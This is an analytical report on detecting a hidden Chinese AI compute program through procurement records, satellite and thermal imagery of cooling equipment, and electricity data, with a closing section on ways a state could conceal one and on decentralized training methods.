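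The closure of Chinese records is far from complete. In November 2026, Radio Free Asia, Reuters and Bloomberg all published reports based on Chinese procurement or loan records, some of them only weeks old. Radio Free Asia linked to an archived copy of the Jinan notice, so the evidence will remain available if the original disappears.

Government procurement documents still show little enough state spending on computing centers that a large addition would stand out. Reuters counted 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, up from 2.4 billion in 2023. The small program would cost about 25 billion yuan a year for two years, so buying it through open government tenders would have roughly doubled the 2024 total. To keep the program secret, the government would have to use classified procurement or let a company do the buying.

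### Canceled and idle projects

Even a complete set of filings can describe a data center that never opens. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that developers had announced more than 500 projects, but only about 150 were certain to be complete by the end of 2024. Some of the rest were still under construction. Reuters found 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

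Announced data center projects often have no visible result, so treating each one as a possible secret would produce hundreds of false alarms. The state could exploit this by declaring a project canceled and then finishing it for a different user. To catch that, an outsider would have to keep checking the sites of canceled projects, which few people have any reason to do.

Epoch AI avoids most phantom projects by adding a planned data center to its catalog only once construction has started. It now estimates that the catalog covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30 to 79%), up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026. Sites that someone has tried to hide are presumably much more common in the capacity the catalog misses.

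Finished data centers are also hard to interpret because many are barely used. Four sources told Reuters that Chinese computing centers were running at 20 to 30% of capacity. An official at a state think tank said that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 such centers. A center that reports few customers could be a failed investment or be working for a customer it doesn't report.

Beijing has begun to reduce this surplus. According to a person familiar with the matter, the state planning agency wants new projects to have a signed agreement with a buyer of computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. If the agency enforces this, fewer empty data centers will be available to disguise a hidden build-up. The agency will also have a list of each new project's customers, though it does not have to publish it.

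## What satellite images reveal about a site

Unlike a project filing, a satellite image shows what stands on a plot. Commercial satellite images have pixels 30 to 50 centimeters across, sharp enough for an analyst to count the fans on a roof. Free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, so a data center appears as a pale rectangle without detail. But they are frequent and go back years, so an analyst can see when builders cleared the land and put on the roof.

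### From cooling units to computing power

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. An outsider who can measure the cooling equipment can therefore estimate how much power the computers could use.

Epoch AI usually starts from a lead, such as a company announcement, news report or social media post. If the lead names only a county, an analyst searches satellite images of the whole county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found a large patch of freshly cleared land there. They recognised the buildings on it from their match with those at an Amazon data center in Indiana.

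The analyst then checks for the cooling units, generators and substation that mark an AI data center, and measures the cooling units. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power available to the computers follows from this:

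IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

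In both cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its model's estimate was nearly perfect. Where it could compare the model only with another estimate, the model's figure was 77 to 118% of that estimate. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

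Misidentifying cooling equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's model once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

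The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the processors, memory, network links and other equipment that each chip needs. The number and type of chips determine the site's computing power in H100e, but Epoch AI often has to infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. At a secret site, an outsider might not know who the owner is.

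### Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders started clearing land for the campus's West, South and North zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. All three zones now have nearly identical three-story buildings, so their shape doesn't indicate which ones contain AI chips.

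Rooftop cooling equipment can help show whether a building holds powerful AI chips. A large AI building would normally have dozens of cooling units, but one building in the North zone had only three cooling towers and several small chillers, and a second had no visible cooling equipment. Neither roof had changed for at least six months, so installation was probably not still under way. Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded the North zone.

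That left four buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. Their cooling equipment could support 286 MW of IT power. The analysts looked for small signs of which buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between.

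Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth looked finished and, according to a local government notice, completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in late December.

Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the wider Horinger New Area. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

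| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling in four buildings could support | 286 MW |
| Reduced to 76% for empty racks | 216 MW |
| Without the building that has not opened | 170 MW |
| Chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power each | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e |

The chip count is plausible, since it would be about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold in time for installation there. But the 90% interval for the computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of where this uncertainty comes from:

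| Changed assumption | H100e at Horinger |
|---|---|
| Cooling capacity wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 or 113,000 |
| Cooling capacity wrong by a factor of 2 | 41,000 or 162,000 |
| All racks in use | 107,000 |
| 34 to 41% of racks in use, as in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | 36,000 to 44,000 |
| The newest of the three buildings not yet running | 41,000 |
| Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 | 200,000 |

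The cooling estimate probably contributes most to the width of the interval, because it could be far too high or far too low. Full racks would raise the result by only about a third, while emptier racks could halve it. This may help explain why the interval extends proportionally further below the central estimate than above it.

The Nvidia figure falls outside the interval. It is reasonable to assume that Huawei's campus uses Huawei chips, but an outsider who found an unexplained site with the same cooling equipment could not rule out smuggled Nvidia chips. The site could then have anywhere from less than half to twice the computing power of the small reference program.

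### Construction at Ajman and power at Colossus

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) examines what an analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs of two known sites, a data center under construction in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis.

Khazna, the developer at Ajman, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the metal framing was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the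 completion of the first phase to December 2026.

So satellite images can expose a false construction date, but they were less informative before the announcement. In May 2024 the Ajman site consisted of two fenced construction yards with some white storage units, and an outsider could not have told from the image that a data center was coming.

At Colossus, the Memphis utility had published a satellite image marked with the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred a similar capacity. This agreed with the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. The estimate depended on the published capacity of a similar substation nearby, which a Chinese grid company would be unlikely to release for a secret site.

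Photographs from an airplane also showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15. After public complaints, the company removed the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Counting visible equipment is one of the most reliable uses of such images, because the analyst doesn't need to know what is happening inside the building.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that ordinary images can't show chips or racks, but argues that they can verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity. For example, the federation's study puts Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus at about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity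 of 300 MW.

An image taken before the roof goes on may show the layout of the foundations, from which an analyst could estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold. Satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst could do this even if nobody suspected the site during construction, provided that a satellite happened to take a sharp, cloud-free image in the right weeks.

### Thermal images

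Ordinary photographs rarely show whether the computers in a finished data center are running, because the building changes little from the outside. Thermal sensors measure how warm its surfaces are. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that heat is visible at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. According to SatVu, this heat shows almost in real time which parts of a site are active.

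SatVu has an interest in making its product look good, and Rockdale is an easy test because it is huge and its purpose was already known. Still, the method could help check projects listed as idle or canceled in China's construction records. If a data center that officially failed to find customers is as hot as a busy one, someone is probably using it. SatVu launched another thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, which should make it easier to get repeated images of the same site.

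Heat reveals less about a site's purpose, because bitcoin mines and AI data centers both turn electricity into heat around the clock. Rockdale's thermal image would look much the same if its machines were training AI models. Surface temperature also depends on the weather and the type of cooling, so an analyst can't convert it directly into megawatts.

### Clymer's classifier

A computer program could examine far more images than a human analyst. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

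Cooling equipment may explain that pattern. Large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data center normally uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-meter shipping container. If built on one site, the small reference program would be about 20 times the 10 MW threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of sites above 10 MW nor the rate of false alarms, and they caution that the threshold depends on this single analysis. The sample size matters because a perfect score on a few sites proves little. If a classifier finds all n sites in a test, the lowest detection rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

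lowest detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

The true rate could be as low as 74% with 10 test sites, or 94% with 50. Both figures also depend on the test sites resembling the ones the classifier would have to find in China.

Satellite images might not reveal a data center that doesn't look like a typical one. The Straits Times describes a Huawei data center in Guizhou as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge. Huawei wasn't hiding it, but a program trained to look for flat white roofs could easily overlook it. A site that a state deliberately disguised could be even harder to detect.

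### Searching and checking

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and says automated detection is still mainly a concept. Both conclusions can be true because they concern different tasks. A classifier can be very good at recognising a data center in an image that someone has already selected, but nobody has yet shown that it can find all the data centers in a country.

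In most of the published successes, satellite images were used to check sites already known from other sources. The Madison County search began with news coverage, Horinger had an official ceremony, and Khazna announced the Ajman project itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents. The builders of a secret program would try to avoid leaving these leads. Epoch AI acknowledges that it won't find sites too obscure to appear in any news, rumors or databases.

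Some discoveries come closer to a real search. Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for a Meta data center there. Cottier and Bye also report a broad search for AI data centers across China's major hubs. Only VNET's Ulanqab campus and a Huawei campus at Wuhu seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is some evidence against another site of this size in the hubs, but the search did not cover every large building there, and it left out the rest of the country.

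The best precedent for finding a secret Chinese project is the discovery of missile silos. In 2021 researchers outside government found several large, unannounced silo fields under construction in the deserts of western China. Carnegie Corporation of New York shows one near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, that a researcher publicly identified that July. The images came from a company called Planet. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* reports that Planet operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all land on Earth every day.

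The missile silos were easier to find than a data center would be. They formed a regular grid across hundreds of square kilometers of nearly empty desert, and many were covered by dome-like shelters of a type analysts had already seen at a missile training site. A secret data center could stand in an industrial park among similar-looking factories and commercial data centers.

### Searching a whole country

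China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. One set of detailed images of the whole country would therefore cost at least $144 million at list prices and be out of date within months. A cheaper search would use free images to find new construction, then buy detailed images of only the most promising sites.

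Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, shows that the first step can work. He used Sentinel-2 images to track a standard measure of plant cover:

vegetation index = (near-infrared light − red light) ÷ (near-infrared light + red light)

Healthy plants reflect much more near-infrared than red light, so the index falls when builders clear a field. Construction produced a detectable break at 19 large American data center sites, and at 14 of them the index fell by at least 0.15. The signal would be weaker in the deserts of Gansu or Xinjiang, which have few plants to clear. Janosov also knew where the sites were, whereas a search across China would pick up a similar drop from every new factory, warehouse and housing estate on farmland.

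Suppose that free satellite images showed 50,000 new industrial sites over several years. At $300 per detailed image, buying one of each site would cost $15 million. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the sites, it would produce 500 false alarms in addition to the real data centers. An analyst could probably reject many of these by hand, since a factory may have chimneys and a warehouse may have loading bays on every side.

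Real data centers would be harder to rule out. SemiAnalysis has counted more than 1,000 in China, and even a perfect classifier would flag all of them. The searcher would have to check each one against public records and investigate those without a match. If the records missed only 5%, more than 50 ordinary data centers would look as suspicious as a secret one. Nearby power lines could help rank the unmatched sites by size, but most of these sites would probably belong to companies that had never advertised them.

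*Global Renewables Watch (2025)* suggests that the computing for such a search is manageable. The project mapped commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide using high-resolution satellite images from the second quarter of 2024, and dated their construction as far back as October 2017. The team trained its models on sites that volunteers had marked on OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and built a separate filter to remove false positives. But the paper says the work required large labeled datasets, concentrated engineering and considerable labor. Solar panels and wind turbines are also far more distinctive than a data center's roof.

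A search of this kind would be more likely to find the large reference program than the small one. If each building held as much computing as the average of Horinger's three active buildings, the small program would need about four buildings and the large one about 37. A new campus of 37 heavily cooled buildings would stand out anywhere in China, and analysts would have many months to notice it, since the first Horinger building took 20 months from land clearing to operation. Analysts could mistake four buildings for another commercial campus, even after examining a detailed image.

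## When a hidden load would show in electricity data

A data center that looks like an ordinary commercial campus from above still needs power day and night. The small reference program, at a constant 200 MW, would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, and the large one, at a constant 2 GW, about 17.5 TWh. Allowing for idle computers and cooling, a realistic range for the small program is 1.3 to 2.1 TWh. Chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would cut the large program's use to about 7.4 TWh, before those adjustments.

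### What China publishes

China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局) publishes monthly figures for national electricity use. It divides the total among farming, industry, services and households, and gives separate figures for a few growing sectors. Its *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) puts national use in October 2026 at 870.9 TWh, of which 9.9 TWh went to "internet data services", the category closest to data centers. Provincial statistics offices also publish monthly figures, though some of their releases give generation instead of consumption.

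Plans for power plants and transmission lines appear in government documents, environmental assessments and tenders. 张 (2026), in *电亮北疆 “绿”动未来*, reports that the state grid company in eastern Inner Mongolia started 147 projects in 2025 and completed 80, and names several of them. Outsiders can also follow high-voltage lines in satellite images and estimate the most power they could deliver:

power ≈ 1.73 × voltage × current

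A 220-kilovolt circuit carrying 800 amperes delivers about 300 MW. One such circuit could supply the small program, with a second in reserve. The large program and its cooling would need eight to ten of them, or two or three circuits at 500 kilovolts. A tender for the large program's equipment would look odd in a county with little industry, but a single 220-kilovolt substation would look ordinary among 147 projects.

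The grid companies don't publish individual customers' electricity use, and regular county figures are hard to find. Local numbers tend to appear when officials have growth to publicize. For example, the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that data centers in Gui'an New Area, a computing cluster in Guizhou, used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier.

### From the whole country to one county

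China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to 中国信息报's *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026). That was about 490 TWh, or 5.0%, more than in 2024. The large program's yearly consumption equals 13 days of that growth, and the small program's equals a little over one day.

Ordinary revisions to China's electricity consumption figures are about as large as the load a hidden program would add. In January 2025 the National Energy Administration reported consumption of 9,852 TWh for 2024, but the 5.0% growth it later reported for 2025 implies a 2024 total of about 9,874 TWh. It therefore seems to have raised the 2024 figure by some 20 TWh, more than the large program would use in a year.

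Weather has a bigger effect. Households used 115.5 TWh in October 2025 because unusual heat kept air conditioners running in eastern and central China (Xinhua, *China's power use up 10.4% in October*, 2025). A year later they used 108.1 TWh. The 7.4 TWh difference is five times the large program's monthly consumption.

Forecasts can't provide a precise baseline either. In July 2026 the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expected national consumption to grow by 5 to 6% that year. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports growth of 3.7% over the first ten months. If growth stays at that rate for the full year, the forecast will be too high by at least 135 TWh, nearly as much as eight large programs would use in a year.

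The figures for internet data services look more promising because the category is much smaller. It grew by about 26 TWh, or 40.8%, to 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026. The large program would have used 14.6 TWh in that time, more than half the increase. But to find a hidden load, an analyst would first need to subtract the electricity used by the open build-up. SemiAnalysis counted 24 GW of known data center capacity, which would use 126 to 168 TWh a year at 60 to 80% load. The official category is using only about 107 TWh a year, so the subtraction leaves a negative residual, as it did with some of the chip estimates. This is probably because many racks are empty, the fleet grew during the year and some companies' own data centers are counted under other industries.

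Independent estimates don't narrow this down. Carbon Brief found estimates of data centers' share of Chinese electricity ranging from 0.9 to 2.7%, or 93 to 280 TWh at 2025 consumption. Forecasts for 2030 differ by even more. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, expect data centers to use 289 TWh, while Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts more than two and a half times as much.

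The large program starts to matter at the provincial level. Inner Mongolia generated 714 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 3.0%, according to *1～10月份内蒙古经济向新向优* (郑, 2026). The large program would have taken 2% of that, and about 70% of the increase. Because Inner Mongolia sends a lot of power to other provinces, the program's share of local consumption would be higher, perhaps 3%. Analysts might notice the extra demand, but growth in information technology investment would be an obvious explanation. That investment rose 52.9% over the same period, and the province links it to demand for computing.

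China has roughly 2,800 county-level divisions, which use 3.7 TWh each on average, though a rural county may use far less. The small program would raise an average county's consumption by almost half, and the large one would multiply it nearly sixfold.

| Yearly electricity | Amount | Small program | Large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| National use, 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| National growth in 2025 | about 490 TWh | 0.4% | 4% |
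| Generation in Inner Mongolia* | 858 TWh | 0.2% | 2% |
| Internet data services* | 107 TWh | 1.6% | 16% |
| Data centers in Gui'an New Area* | 4.0 TWh | 43% | 433% |
| Average county-level division | 3.7 TWh | 47% | 473% |

*At the average rate of January to October 2026.

Whether a load stands out depends on how well an analyst can predict consumption without it. A rough rule is:

smallest visible load ≈ 2 × typical prediction error × yearly use

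If the typical error is 1% for the country, 2% for Inner Mongolia and 10% for an average county, the smallest visible load would be about 207 TWh nationally, equal to 12 large programs. In Inner Mongolia it would be about 23 TWh if the province uses two-thirds of what it generates, so the large program would be just too small to see. In an average county it would be 0.7 TWh, less than half the small program. The small program would therefore be obvious in county data, but China doesn't regularly publish those figures.

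### Why a steady load could be a smelter

Even complete county figures would not show what was using the power. Aluminum smelters are the closest match in size. Chinese smelters need about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, so the small program would use as much electricity as a smelter that makes 130,000 tonnes a year. The large program would use as much as smelting 1.3 million tonnes a year, about 3% of China's output. A single smelter with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year draws around 770 MW, nearly four times the small program's load.

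Smelters also run day and night, because the metal in their cells solidifies if the power fails for more than a few hours. Koopmanschap and Barten describe high consumption that stays nearly flat day and night as characteristic of computing sites, but note that chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines share this pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW.

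China has even more steady loads for a data center to blend in with. Industry and construction used 64% of its electricity in 2025. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Dialogue Earth that this industrial share gives China a somewhat more stable load than North America or Europe.

A meter at the site could record rapid changes in power use that don't appear in a monthly total. When thousands of chips train one model, they often compute and pause together, so their power use can jump within seconds. But an operator could smooth these jumps with batteries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use when a state is trying to deceive the inspector.

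### The photograph of the Urals grid

Analysts have nevertheless estimated the power supply of secret sites from published material. Lowenhaupt's CIA article *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves did this for Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals. The output of such a plant is proportional to the electricity it consumes, so analysts could use the load to estimate how much nuclear material the Soviets were making.

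In August 1958 Reeves, who had earlier controlled Boston's power supply from a dispatch center, came across a photograph of the dispatch center in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet magazine Ogonëk had printed it a month before. It showed a wall-sized diagram of power plants, lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters, and the edges of the board were cropped out.

Reeves started with a hydroelectric station near Perm. He recognised it because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of how its lines connected. Other publications described two lines from there to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the next panel and work outward. A British delegation had visited two power plants in 1957 and reported five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the numbers of dots on two panels.

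One power line was still missing, and a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals described it as running 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. But when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he instead reached Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets enriched uranium.

By April 1959 he had estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant that July, and the images showed that his estimate for the plant was only about 10% too high.

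The photograph was a small part of the evidence. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from reconnaissance balloons established where several of the lines ran. He also knew roughly where the three nuclear complexes were before he began, so he was measuring the supply to suspected sites rather than searching the Urals for an unexplained load. Other CIA analysts were trying something closer to such a search, by subtracting ordinary consumption from total generation to see what was left. Their managers doubted that either method would give reliable results.

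The enrichment plant was also large for its region. In a 1961 report, the CIA estimated that the Urals had 6,500 MW of generating capacity, so the plant drew the equivalent of 15% of that, through ten high-voltage lines. By comparison, the large program's 2 GW would be about 2% of Inner Mongolia's average output. The margin of error on Reeves's main estimate was 150 MW, three-quarters of the small program's load.

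An outsider could now trace power lines using satellite images alone. This would help assess a suspicious Chinese site that someone had already found, especially if its lines could carry far more power than its official purpose required. But lines often have spare capacity, so they would give only an upper limit on the site's load.

### Power monitoring in AI agreements

Inspectors under an international agreement might get the customer data that outsiders lack. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found power monitoring in five, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten judge that power monitoring works at 100,000 H100e if nobody hides the load but only partly if somebody does, and that active concealment defeats it at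 10,000 H100e.

The method needs the utilities to cooperate, which Koopmanschap and Barten see as a serious limit when a state is hostile to inspection. The Chinese state owns the grid companies, so inspectors would have to rely on records from the government they were checking or install their own meters, which they could do only at sites they knew about.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than power. They point out that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and that a state could train a model across many sites of that size. They think a state could also covertly arrange a supply of hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. As an example of what governments can build, they note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

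A hidden program becomes harder to detect from its electricity use as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If Chinese chips improved at that rate, a program of 1 million H100e built five years from now would need only about 190 MW, slightly less than the small program needs today.

Koopmanschap and Barten still see value in combining power data with satellite images, because the two methods fail for different reasons. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse in satellite images might have an unexplained 200 MW power connection.

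### Electricity that the data would miss

A program could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. China's consumption figures are supposed to include the power factories generate for themselves, but the figures depend on the factories' reports, and a secret site might not file any.

Wind and solar power alone would not be enough. Invezz's *China data center capacity to double by 2030 driven by AI, HPC* (2026) describes a data center at Ulanqab with 200 MW of wind power, 100 MW of solar power and a 180 MWh battery. Wind typically produces about 35% of its capacity and solar about 18%, so the site would get an average of 88 MW, less than half of what the small program needs. The battery stores less than an hour of the program's consumption and can deliver only 45 MW at a time.

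Coal would be more practical. One 300 MW generating unit, a common size in China, could run the small program on about 1,400 tonnes of coal a day, or 20 railroad wagons. Nobody could find that in fuel statistics, since Inner Mongolia alone mined 1.09 billion tonnes in the first ten months of 2026. The power plant would be easy to see. Power lines leading from it to a neighboring building instead of the grid would be a useful but ambiguous clue, because Chinese aluminum companies have long run their own coal plants.

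A data center could also take over the connection of a factory that had closed. The lines and substation would already be there, so there would be no tender for them, and the new load would replace the old one in the provincial total. Such connections may be getting easier to find, because electricity use by China's energy-intensive manufacturers fell year on year in October 2026 for the third month in a row. An analyst might notice that consumption hadn't dropped after a smelter closed, but other factories often expand at the same time, which could have the same effect.

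In the western provinces, even a large new load might not require new power plants. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia reports strong energy performance during 2021-25* (2025) reports that Inner Mongolia was the first region in China to pass 150 GW of "new energy" capacity, mostly wind and solar. The grid can't always use all the power these plants could produce. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) reports that the amount of wasted wind and solar power rose in early 2026. Data centers can absorb this surplus, Simeng Deng, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, told AFP (*China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, 2026). Someone who looked only for unexplained new power plants would therefore miss a program that used existing ones.

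Finally, the published figures may be wrong. Electricity data have a better reputation than most Chinese statistics because they come from meters. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he trusted power consumption more than his province's GDP figures. But local officials with energy-saving targets have a reason to understate consumption, and a utility can put a customer in the wrong category by mistake or on instruction.

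The government could also leave a secret customer out of its consumption figures. Omitting the large program's 17.5 TWh from the 2025 total would have lowered that year's growth from 5.0% to 4.8%. Outsiders could not detect the omission by comparing consumption with generation, because the two published totals already differ by far more than that. The national statistics bureau (国家统计局) reported 9,716 TWh of generation for 2025, about 650 TWh less than the country used, probably in large part because its figure covers only larger producers and leaves out most rooftop solar.

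## Ways of building that weaken several signals at once

A government that wanted to hide a data center could weaken the evidence from satellites, construction records and electricity data all at once through its choice of site. It could spread the chips over many small sites, put them in a working factory, build underground or underwater, use computers abroad, or take over part of a known data center. Spreading, disguising or burying a data center wouldn't change the chip residual, because it would still need the same number of chips, but chips abroad or in known data centers would not appear in that residual.

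### How small a site must be to disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state does try to hide a site, they think nobody can rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Their main reason is that small data centers have the same cooling equipment as other buildings, and that there are many more of them to check:

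| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with the same equipment | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% | 10,000–30,000 |

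A site of 10,000 H100e fits on about 2,000 square meters, so the building would be fairly small but have as much cooling as a very large one. The worldwide counts are probably too low, partly because they miss many Chinese sites.

The 10,000 figure rests only on the test of Clymer's image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this test can show that detection works at that size, but not that it fails for smaller sites. A more thorough search might find those, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that there is too little research on active concealment, so their range for hidden sites is based on judgment.

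The limit depends more on power than on computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e, which fits Nvidia's chips. At the 2 kilowatts assumed for the reference programs, a 10 MW site would hold only 5,000 H100e, so a state that relied on Chinese chips would need twice as many sites for the same computing capacity if it wanted to stay below the limit.

### Many small sites

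The small reference program would need more than 20 sites to keep each one below 10 MW, and the large program would need more than 200. A 10 MW site uses at most 0.09 TWh a year, about 2% of an average Chinese county's consumption, so it would not stand out even if China published county figures. Few researchers would investigate a project filing for a building that small.

But more sites also mean more chances of exposure. If each site has the same independent chance p of becoming known, then:

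chance that at least one becomes known = 1 − (1 − p)^(number of sites)

If each site has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is found is 64% for 20 sites and almost 100% for 200. Outsiders would learn little from finding one, though, because it would be only 5% of the 20-site program and most people would take it for an ordinary server building.

The state can split a program across sites with little loss if it mainly wants to run finished models, because each copy of a model can work alone. Training a new model this way is harder. The chips normally all work on the same version of the model and exchange corrections after every step, so slow connections between sites would leave them idle.

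One solution is to build very fast connections between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber. Each training step would take almost five seconds and each exchange of data less than a quarter of a second, so splitting the run would make it at most 5% longer. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

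Spreading training across linked sites would not help much with concealment. The sites in the example draw 300 to 800 MW each, which makes them far too large to hide from satellites. Each connection between them carries 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable, and all that fiber would have to be buried. But a link between two data centers isn't suspicious by itself, since Microsoft, Google and others are already building interconnected gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

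The other solution is to exchange results less often. In a Google method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then reports how its weights (the numbers that a model learns) have changed:

shared change = average over all sites of (old weights − site's new weights)

A coordinating computer uses this average to update the shared model, and the sites continue from there. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version in which no site has to wait for the others. With the chips split into eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones. At 5 billion parameters, the split version averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for the conventional one. The method needed roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

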